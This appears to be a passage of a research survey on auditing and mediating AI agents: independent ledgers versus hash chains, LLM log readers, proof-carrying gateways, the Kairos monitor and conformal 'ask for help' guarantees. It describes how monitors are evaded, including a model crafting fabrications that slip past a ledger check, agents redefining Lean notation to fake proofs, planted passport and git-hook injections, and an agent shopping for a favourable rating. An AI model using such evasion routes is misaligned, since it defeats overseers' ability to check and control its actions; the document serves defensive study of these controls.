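One experiment tested whether a hash chain makes a record truthful. It added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The ledger caught all 28 omissions and fabrications, while the hash chain caught none.

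The hash chain could not have detected the false records, because the harness computed it over whatever the harness had written. The test was easy for the ledger, since the researchers knew in advance what was false. Harder tests used copies of genuine records in which a script had removed, changed or added one item.

| Runs | How the researchers tested the ledger | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
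|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One unseen record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 | One unseen record at a time, all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 runs provide the best evidence. The check exempts text that a harness may legitimately add, and for the DeepSeek runs, the researchers wrote some of these exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

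Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add fabrications that the check would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because the check tested only whether the sentence had a counterpart in the ledger. A stricter version, which accepts each genuine sentence only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

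The ledger revealed omissions that nobody had planted. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves no record of the reply or the rejection. Rejections for this reason or one other left the record incomplete in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so they had no effect on the outside world, but the record omits what the agent tried to do, which an investigator may need to know.

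### Language models as readers of the log

A firm without a second record might ask a language model to check the log for signs of falsification. Dai and colleagues tested three models and a group of people on this task, using the 115 altered records from the Sonnet 5 runs and their originals.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
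| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Omissions were harder to spot. When asked whether a record was faithful, Sonnet 5 labeled 7 of 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, labeling 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones unfaithful. Newer models may detect clumsy edits more often, but by the lemma, no reader can detect an omission from the record alone if an honest run could have left the same record.

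The models were still useful for identifying the software fault, which they named correctly in 74% to 91% of the Sonnet 5 runs. However, all three overestimated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A trained model that reads only the agent's log may therefore confidently return "supported" when the right verdict is "undecidable".

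### Sixteen frameworks, none with an outside record

Dai and colleagues also surveyed sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log written by their own software, and one of those logs has a checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log. The researchers excluded Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

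Language models did most of the reading for this survey. One had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and a model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen. On the remaining verdict, the second model gave partial credit and the first gave none. Two people reviewed a sample of verdicts on other properties, but none on this one. They agreed with 26 of 33, just below the 80% threshold the researchers had set. The survey covers only the frameworks' built-in features. A firm can still put its own logging proxy around any of them, as the researchers did.

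### How accurate is the second writer?

Zhao's model assumes that independent writers record accurately. If the mail gateway loses the record of a delivery, a violation can go undetected. If the authorization server loses the record of a grant, an email that met the policy looks like a violation, and the auditor wrongly returns "contradicted".

In the GPT-5.5 runs, the *Hearsay* ledger exactly matched the model provider's own stored copies of all 708 calls. That is strong evidence that it recorded those calls accurately, but an accurate record can still contain false information. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached either the model or the harness's record, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic contained the false results. The ledger also kept a separate record of exit codes, the numbers programs use to report success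 or failure. This record revealed the falsification in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

Independent logs can also fail without deception. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software caused the partial loss of more than two weeks of customers' security logs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft confirms partial loss of security log data on multiple platforms* (2024). The affected products included Entra, which manages sign-ins and access. A firm that relied on Entra for its log of grants could have ended up in state D.

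In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain. When the database confirmed writes before storing them on disk, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still passed verification because only the newest entries were missing. When the database stored each decision before the service answered, no decision that a client received was missing in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. These runs covered thirteen kinds of fault, such as crashes and full storage, but not power loss. If the service could not write the record, it gave no decision, so a client set to fail closed refused the call.

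This is good evidence that a log of grants can stay complete through many ordinary faults, though all the tests ran on one laptop. Keeping the log complete slowed the service to a median of 58.5 decisions per second for a single customer. The log recorded every decision, but it did not show whether an allowed action took place. In 287 cases the client never received the recorded decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second timeout in the service's own client software. An auditor who counts every recorded "allow" as a completed action would therefore count too many actions.

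Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions while the programs that forward the logs went down for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, the independent access logs kept by the gateway and server missed 30% of actions, and the agent's own telemetry missed 19%. The independent logs missed more in this case because their forwarding program skipped lines written while it was down. A third record, the final state of the files and data together with outgoing messages, revealed some of the lost actions, but 6.8% of actions appeared in none of the three.

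Theodoro estimated how many actions were missing with capture-recapture, a method for counting a hidden population from the overlap between incomplete lists. Let T be the number of actions found only in the telemetry or access logs, E the number found only in the final state, and B the number found in both. Then:

*estimated number in no record = E × T / B*

Suppose T = 120, E = 12 and B = 180. The final state shows 180 of the 300 logged actions, or 60%. If it also shows 60% of the actions missing from the logs, then the 12 it shows are 60% of 20, and the other 8 are missing from every record. The formula gives the same answer, 12 × 120 / 180 = 8.

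The method's 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed. Technical problems ruled out another 23 runs. If all 23 count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300 runs, too few to show that it reaches its 90% target. Without the final state, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages affected both sets of logs.

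These estimates are consistent with Zhao's lemma because they rely on an extra assumption that the records can't confirm, which is that the final state shows lost actions as often as logged ones. In a simulation with a fifth more loss among actions invisible in the final state, the interval contained the true total only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so the result gave no sign of the problem. An agent that wanted to hide its actions would have good reason to cause this kind of loss. The method also estimates only the number of actions, so an auditor still wouldn't know which ones were missing or whether anyone had approved them.

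Numbering the entries reveals some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, has independent witnesses number the entries on each channel, so that an omission leaves a gap in the sequence. An action on a channel without a witness gets no number, so omitting it leaves no gap. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, and an interval based on the gateway's sequence numbers contained the true total in only 0.2% of trials.

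The services that an agent uses can also act as second writers. Under the protocol in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), each service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. But a service could collude with the people who run the agent, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, there is no receipt. The owner can verify each receipt but still needs other evidence that none are missing.

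### Why scores need a trivial baseline

Some methods get perfect scores without providing useful information. One method that Theodoro used for comparison took the number of recorded actions as the minimum the agent had taken. It was right in all 277 runs because it set no upper limit.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, show how much this can matter for a detector. One of their tests uses 1,187 agent configurations, some of which give the agent tools or permissions that its task doesn't require. A detector has to flag the unnecessary ones. Its score, called F1, combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of unnecessary permissions that it flags:

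F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Flagging everything gives perfect recall and an F1 of 0.601. Combining five scanning rules gives a recall of 0.910 and an F1 of 0.654. These figures imply that about 43% of flags are correct when everything is flagged, and about 51% with the combined rules. The combined rules are better, but a buyer who saw only the 0.654 might think the improvement was much larger.

The advantage also depends on where the configurations came from. On two of the six sources, the combined rule scored slightly below flagging everything. On another, it scored 0.961, but a rule that kept the first permission on each list and flagged the rest scored 1.000, because that dataset always listed the necessary permission first.

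A claim of complete reporting needs the same comparison, because the invoice firm could reach 100% coverage by sending every action to the clerk. The firm should therefore also report how many flags the clerk receives and what share of them deserve attention.

A check that never flags anything produces no false alarms. To show that their check was not simply too lenient, Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger from a different run, and the check flagged all 199.

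## Gateways that check each action of an AI agent

An auditor who relies on a log needs evidence that no action can bypass the system that writes it. A gateway, which is a program between an agent and everything the agent can act on, can supply that evidence. It lets an action through only after a check, so it can also stop an action before it takes effect. Its designers have to show that no path leads around it. As evidence of this, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, October 2026) presents a theorem that depends on stated assumptions. *Governed MCP*, by Daeyeon Son, presents a count of the paths, which Son has since had to correct.

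### A proof with every call

Ciliberto and his colleagues designed their system for people who delegate work to an agent they can't inspect, such as another company's. The parties sign a contract, written in a formal language, that contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that triggers payment, and a list of tools the agent may use. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds whatever the contract protects, such as a passport or a deposit. The agent can act on the outside world only by asking the Airlock to run one of the listed tools.

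With each request, the agent must supply a proof that the clauses will stay true throughout the call, whatever the outside services return. The Airlock generates the statement to be proved from the contract, a model of what the tool can do, and the information the agent can see. A small program called the proof checker then tests whether the agent's proof establishes that statement. The Airlock runs the call only if the proof passes, and otherwise the agent gets an error message.

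The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from 1997 in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical and easier. The agent can therefore use any AI system to find proofs, while the part that everyone has to trust stays small, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

If the agent could write the statement to be proved, it could submit a valid proof of something irrelevant. It could also redefine the notation so that the required statement becomes "true". *Proof-Carrying Contracts* reports that agents have already exploited notation this way in a system that accepted proofs written in the language Lean.

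### A three-night trip for at most €2,000

In the researchers' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses apply at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, the passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel booked must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. In slightly simplified symbols:

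*spent ≤ 2,000 ∧ disclosed ⊆ {consulate} ∧ for every (h, n, m) in booked: rating(h) ≥ 7*

Here (h, n, m) is a booking of hotel h for night n at amount m. The agency earns a separate €300 once the three nights are confirmed and the visa is granted. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass first, the Airlock refunds the family. The paper illustrates the contract with this session, in which the agent is partly dishonest.

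| Agent's request | Result | Reason or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for €260 | Refused | No sufficient rating on record |
| Rate the Belvedere | Runs | Records a 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Runs | Returns the same 5 |
| Rate the Aurora | Runs | Records an 8 |
| Book the Aurora for €900 | Runs | Commitments rise to €900 |
| Send the passport to an address found in an email | Refused | The address is not the consulate's |
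| Collect the €300 | Refused | The visa is still pending |
| Collect the €300 after the visa arrives | Runs | The Airlock pays the agency |

The agent chose the Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission, and an attacker had planted the email about the passport. The Airlock detects neither cause. It blocks both calls because they require proofs of false statements, which have no valid proofs.

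Booking the €900 room for the first night leaves €1,100 of the budget, so the agent can book the other two nights at €500 each, for a total of €1,900. A simpler gateway might cap each night at €600. The total could then never exceed €1,800, but the gateway would refuse the €900 room even though the whole trip costs less than €2,000. The researchers prove that no safe rule with the same tool models and the same view of the situation can permit a call that fails the Airlock's condition.

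Both parties can read the Airlock's log, which the paper defines as a list of readings and accepted requests with their proofs. A refused request doesn't have to appear there, so the family might never learn that the agent tried to send the passport to a stranger. Ferrando's arrangement would keep a record of the attempt, because a separate audit monitor records failed attempts.

### What the agent has to prove

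Let s be the state of affairs before a call and C the contract's clauses. The tool's model, D, says which states s′ can arise during or after a call with input i. The call is admissible in state s if

*(∃s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))*

The second half requires the clauses to hold in every state that the model allows, including states halfway through the call. The first half requires the model to allow at least one state. Otherwise, a call that the model doesn't describe would pass, because there would be no states in which to test the clauses. The invoice-paying firm's formula was empty in the same way when no payment fell within its scope.

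The agent usually sees only part of the state; the travel agent, for example, never sees the passport's contents. The agent therefore has to prove that the call is admissible in every state that satisfies the clauses and matches what it can see. For a payment, this often reduces to simple arithmetic. If commitments stand at €900 and the next room costs at most €500, the agent has to show that 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000, which Lean's built-in automation can do.

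While the agent prepares its proof, prices may move, emails may arrive and deadlines may approach. The Airlock meanwhile runs regular control steps, in which it reads the current state and either waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request sets a maximum number of control steps, and the proof must hold after any number up to that limit. Once the limit has passed, the Airlock won't run the call. This prevents the fault Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, in which a system relies on an old verdict after the facts have changed.

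### Seven assumptions

The theorem that sums up the guarantees applies to every agent, even a malicious one, and to every sequence of requests and proofs. Under this theorem, the protection the parties specified holds in the real world from the start of the contract until it closes. For contracts in the standard form, like the travel contract, the Airlock releases the payment only if the goal really held when settlement began. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

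In the researchers' argument, the first four assumptions below imply that the state, as the contract describes it, always satisfies the clauses. The next two extend this guarantee to the world itself, and isolation makes the guarantee independent of the agent.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
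| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that a call can produce | The model omits a booking fee |
| Start and control | The contract starts with its clauses satisfied, and control steps keep them so | The Airlock waits past the deadline |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the agent proved | Software swaps the hotel after the check |
| Fidelity | The state remains a true description of the world | The hotel charges more than the record shows |
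| Adequacy | The clauses imply the protection that the parties specified | The clauses limit room prices but not total spending |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock runs | The agent has the card number and pays directly |

Isolation turns the proof gate into complete mediation. Suppose that the agent has committed €900 through the Airlock and then pays another hotel €1,500 directly. If the record still shows €900, it is no longer accurate, so fidelity fails. If the record rises to €2,400, a change that the tool models didn't include has broken the clauses, so coverage fails. If the designers widened the models to allow for any direct payment the agent might make, the agent could never prove a call admissible, because it might overspend while the call was running.

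The researchers therefore propose restricting the agent's access instead of predicting its behaviour. The agent would run in a container or small virtual machine with no route to the network and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. The other assumptions then concern only the tools, the services and the Airlock, so the parties can assess them once and reuse the result for any agent.

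The network ban has one exception. The agent may send data to the provider that runs its language model, if the contract allows it. The provider then receives whatever the agent reads, even though every tool call carries a proof. A firm that treats disclosure to the provider as an in-scope action would have to run the model itself or have it run inside protected hardware.

### Payments, and what Lean can confirm

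Whether the tool models and records are faithful depends on how each service works. The paper shows this with a ledger for payments. For each payment instruction j, let aⱼ be the amount actually charged, uⱼ the limit that the payment provider has set, and rⱼ the amount that the Airlock has reserved in its ledger. The record is faithful if

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j

Adding up the instructions shows that total charges can't exceed total reservations. The contract's clause keeps reservations within the budget, so the charges stay within it too.

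The second inequality holds because the Airlock writes the reservation into the ledger before it asks the provider for, say, a virtual card with a spending limit, and never lowers or removes an entry. If it recorded spending only when a receipt arrived, the total would omit payments in progress. The first inequality depends on the provider. If the provider lets a charge exceed a card's limit by a few per cent, the Airlock has to reserve that margin as well. If the provider enforces no limit, the proof about the Airlock does not apply to the family's bank balance.

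*Proof-Carrying Contracts* formalises its system in Lean 4. According to the paper, the code repository contains the definitions and machine-checked proofs, links them to the corresponding results in the paper and states their assumptions. The paper refers readers to the repository for the list of theorems that the checked proofs cover. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a particular sandbox has no second network connection or that a payment company respects its limits. The seL4 proofs likewise depend on their hardware assumptions.

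The paper also reports no trial of how often agents find the proofs in time or finish useful work. The researchers say such a trial should count refused calls and completed tasks as well as violations, so that a gateway can't look successful by refusing everything.

### A proved record and a true fact

The travel contract uses a trained model to judge whether a hotel suits a family, because no formula can express this. Both parties choose the model and its instructions when they sign the contract, and they agree to treat the model's ratings as true. The model rates each hotel from photos and reviews, and the Airlock stores the rating. The agent must prove that the stored rating is at least 7 before it can book the hotel.

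The theorem thus guarantees that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel's owner could write its description to get a high rating from the model, and the agent's proof would still be valid. PeerReview has the same limit with its weather station, since the log accurately shows what the station reported, but not the actual wind speed.

Storing the verdict does stop the agent from asking about the same hotel until it gets a better answer. It doesn't stop the agent from shopping around. Suppose that the model wrongly gives one unsuitable hotel in ten a rating of 7 or more, and that its mistakes are independent. An agent that has 20 unsuitable partner hotels to try will find at least one it can book with probability

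1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. An agent pursuing a particular outcome will search for the model's mistakes, so an error rate measured on randomly chosen hotels understates the problem. The researchers suggest testing the model on borderline and adversarial cases, fixing which evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts to get a favourable verdict.

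Records from ordinary services need the same care. A digital signature can prove that a booking service sent a confirmation, which is enough if the confirmation is the only goal, but the hotel may still cancel the room. If the family wants the room to still be available when the agency gets paid, the contract must also require the hotel's commitment to hold it until a stated time and proof that this time hasn't passed.

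### From 123 paths to 59

*Governed MCP* describes a gateway that Son built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system in which agents run in a sandbox above the kernel. The gateway checks calls that agents make through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, without requiring the agents to prove anything.

A new count led Son to withdraw the claim of 123 fully mediated paths. A program running inside the system made the count by listing each path from an agent to the system and recording how the gateway checks it.

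| Type of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions available inside the sandbox | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths in the third column need no check because they either only read descriptive information or reach no protected resource. The six open paths do reach protected resources, and Son plans to bring them under the gateway in a later version. The gateway therefore checks 73% of all paths, or 88% of the 49 that need a check. Neither percentage measures the share of an agent's actions that are checked, because an agent might send nearly all its actions through a single path, and an attacker who knew about the six open paths would use those.

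A count of 59 paths also can't rule out a sixtieth. Son argues from the code that there isn't one. The function that runs a tool is not available outside the kernel, and the system refuses to load an agent program that requests any function outside the list of 18. This argument covers calls for which the agent waits for an answer. It also relies on the compiler that creates the sandbox, and Son notes that researchers have found faults in such compilers that let programs escape.

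The comparison with the Airlock is less one-sided than it looks, because the theorem in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* assumes isolation, while Son's count is an attempt to test whether something like it holds. If an Airlock had an unnoticed second path to the network, the theorem would not apply, and the proof checker would still accept correct proofs with no sign of the problem. Anyone who deploys an Airlock therefore still has to make a list like Son's. The theorem's advantage is that it specifies exactly what the list must establish.

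### A trained gate and 101 test calls

Son's gateway first runs fixed checks on each tool call, covering its format, the agent's privileges, the rate of calls and known attack patterns. A language model with about 7 billion parameters then judges whether the call is dangerous. To save time, the gateway compares how strongly the model favours "Safe" and "Dangerous" as the next word, rather than having it write an answer, and converts the difference into a degree of confidence. The gateway then applies twelve fixed policy rules.

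The gateway blocks a call if the model classifies it as dangerous with more than 90% confidence. If the confidence is between 70% and 90%, the gateway lets the call through and logs a warning. The action is then both checked and flagged, but the flag comes too late to prevent any irreversible effects.

If the model is unavailable, the gateway fails closed and refuses every tool call on the system until the model recovers. The published algorithm returns this refusal without adding it to the log, although the paper's text says the log records every decision. Failing closed also doesn't help when the model is running but gives a confident wrong answer.

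To measure how often that happens, Son wrote and labelled 101 test calls, of which 37 were dangerous and 64 harmless. The full gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls and missed 7, and it also blocked 9 harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 0.769 (30/39) and its recall 0.811 (30/37). Its F1, which combines the two and is also used by CatchBench, was 0.789.

With the trained model switched off, the gateway caught only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls and its F1 fell to 0.357. That score implies 9 false alarms, the same number as with the model on, so on this test the model helped the gateway catch 20 more dangerous calls without adding false alarms.

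| Gateway | Dangerous calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 30 of 37 | 9 of 64 | 0.789 |
| Without the trained model | 10 of 37 | 9 of 64 | 0.357 |
| Refusing everything | 37 of 37 | 64 of 64 | 0.536 |

The last row is a trivial baseline, like the one for CatchBench, calculated from the same 101 calls. It has a higher F1 than the fixed checks because F1 does not count harmless calls that are correctly allowed through.

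The test is small, and its author also built the system. Even if the 37 dangerous calls were a random sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 66% and 91%. Results on other tests vary widely. On 260 operating-system actions from related work by Son, the full gateway caught 169 of 176 dangerous ones and blocked no harmless ones. On XSTest, a public benchmark that includes harmless requests worded like dangerous ones, the same language model, used alone, judged 86% of the harmless requests unsafe. A firm would therefore have to test the gateway on its own agent's payments and emails.

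Closing the six open paths would complete the count, but the model would still miss dangerous calls like the 7 in the test.

### Holding an action until someone can judge it

Sometimes the evidence needed to judge an action doesn't exist yet when the agent makes its request. *Kairos*, by Kristoffer Hempel and colleagues, therefore lets its monitor release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent carries on. The monitor decides on a held action just before it would become irreversible. Such a monitor can both suppress and insert actions, like the edit automata of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker.

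In one example, an agent setting up a software project follows an online guide in which an attacker has planted an instruction to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the project. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a fixed policy can neither forbid this one nor approve it as safe. The monitor puts the script into a copy of the project folder that only the agent sees. When the agent continues its work and saves a new version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, and a reviewer discards the script after seeing what it does.

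How long the monitor can hold an action depends on what the agent needs back. The monitor can keep file changes in the copy. If a request returns only a success message, as an email to a supplier would, the monitor can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. It could do the same with a payment, unless the agent needed the bank's reference number for its next step. If the agent needs the real answer, such as the text of a web page, the monitor has to decide at once.

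The agent runs in a virtual machine, and the monitor sits outside it. Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves:

- Every effect on the outside world passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These properties follow from the design if the file, network and control channels are the only ways out and the host computer and the monitor work correctly. *Kairos* offers no machine-checked proof. It also treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider doesn't collude with an attacker, which is the same exception that the Airlock can make.

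The guarantees don't cover whether the monitor releases the right actions. A fixed policy decides most cases. It releases an action if the values that determine what the action does, such as an email's recipient, come from sources the firm has declared trusted, and if the destination is allowed to receive the data. If the policy can't establish that an action meets both conditions, the monitor holds it for a person or a language model to decide. This reviewer has to read untrusted text, so an attacker may deceive it. The trusted base for the three guarantees therefore excludes the reviewer. It can release only actions the policy has deferred and can't overturn a refusal. When the reviewer is a language model, a failed call or an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.

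On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, the team measured how well this works with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing every deferred action | About the same as with the reviewer | 42.7% |

In the harmless runs, the policy alone released 83% of the actions, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one of the rest. The trained model contributed almost nothing to security here and about half of the usefulness. This division of labour seems better than Son's, which relies on the trained model for most detections. However, AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so the team attached the monitor through an adapter. The figures measure the quality of the decisions, not whether anything can escape from the virtual machine.

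Holding an action makes an agent less useful when later steps depend on that action. On a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Pausing also has to work reliably. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that their stop functions were weaker than documented.

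*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes another gateway with three outcomes. The agent must state what its action will do, for example which records it will change, and the gateway compares those claims with facts held on its own server. If the claims contradict the facts, the gateway refuses the action. If the comparison is uncertain, it sends the action to a person as a draft. The agent's statement can never give it more authority than it already had. In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the gateway let through none of 96 serious contradictions. They require the gateway to check the current facts again after a person approves a draft, but they haven't tested that step. They also give no guarantee for actions that bypass the gateway.

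When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted instructions to get around the defence in *Kairos*, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that got past it targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's. The firm's invoice-paying agent does this kind of task. If a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice, a reviewer that reads only the invoice and the task may see nothing wrong, but the firm's short program would find that the number doesn't match the purchase order.

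## Robots that ask for help: a statistical guarantee for a learned check

Son's 101 test calls show how often one trained model missed a dangerous action, but they prove nothing about its future errors. Statistical methods can provide a proof, but only about how often a model will be wrong, not about any single case. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied one such method, conformal prediction, to robots that plan with a language model in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, acts alone if only one option remains plausible and otherwise asks a person. It therefore checks or flags every step it plans, and the guarantee limits how often the check misses. Researchers have since developed related methods for agents that operate phones, call tools and answer financial questions.

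### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, which could cause a fire. A language model reads a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds option E for anything not on the list. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and KnowNo records the probability the model gives each letter. Using single letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on their length.

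These probabilities can't be taken at face value, because a model may give 95% to options that are right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this with past cases whose right answers are known:

1. People collect N cases, called the calibration set, and label the right option in each.
2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
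3. The user chooses an error allowance ε. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.

If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the person chooses from the set, or stops the robot if the right option isn't there.

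### Ninety-nine cases and a 10% allowance

With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, KnowNo keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. Here are three possible results for the microwave, where the plastic bowl is always the right choice.

| Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other options together | Prediction set | What the robot does |
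|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Both bowls | Asks the person |
| 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Plastic bowl | Heats the plastic bowl |
| 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Metal bowl | Heats the metal bowl without asking |

The last row is a miss. Misses are limited because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It has a 90% chance of landing in the lowest 90, and the prediction set then contains the right option. A miss can happen only in the other 10% of cases.

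This argument does not require the model to be good. A poor model gives low probabilities to the right options in the calibration set, which raises the threshold, enlarges the prediction sets and makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model, Google's PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5 in a version of the kitchen test without the physical robot, 87% of plans were still right, against a target of 85%, but KnowNo asked for help in 86% of cases, up from 67%.

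The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. With 99 cases, about one calibration set in a hundred would lead to prediction sets that contain the right option less than 82% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the promised rate would hold for 99% of calibration sets. For tasks with several steps, labelling 400 cases took about four hours.

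In such tasks, each action affects what the robot sees next, so KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. A threshold calibrated on these scores keeps the right option in the prediction set at every step in at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks.

### Success and help rates on real robots

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods planned equally well. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. In another, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

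| Task and target | Method | Right plans | Completed tasks | Cases with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The proof assumes that the written description of the scene is accurate, that the robot can carry out the plan, and that the person always answers correctly. If the person had chosen wrongly in a tenth of the kitchen cases where the robot asked, success could have fallen by another 6.7 percentage points.

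The allowance also applies to all cases, including those in which a person helps. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of cases. If all the wrong plans, 13% of the total, had occurred in those cases, about 39% of its unsupervised actions would have been wrong and the guarantee would still have held. Someone who plans to leave the robot alone would probably care more about that figure than about the overall rate.

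Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the help rates are a poor guide to how often a current planner would ask for help. Newer methods can also reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce small prediction sets, and in its experiments the robot asked for help less often than with the comparison methods.

### Phone agents, financial questions and the choice of denominator

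Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, adapted the idea to agents that tap and type on a phone. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score. The phone carries out the action if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise another model decides whether to cancel it, reconsider it or ask the user. The threshold is the highest one for which

(harmful calibration actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

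where n is the number of calibration actions and α is the user's risk budget. Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out autonomously. However, their formula divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, carries out 100 and 10 of those are harmful, it has met the 1% budget even though 10% of its autonomous actions did harm. And if only 0.5% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a large enough calibration set would let it carry out everything, with a detection rate of zero.

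CORA's results also depend on the test cases. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones. On 150 harmless tasks that its own team wrote, it intervened unnecessarily in only 0.42% of steps.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use the more useful denominator, the answers that an AI system releases without human review. In their workflow, one model answers a question and another scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts, after which an expert takes over. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers the system would have released. For each candidate rule, Cho and Sun calculate the probability of finding so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit, and they approve the rule only if this probability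 is very small.

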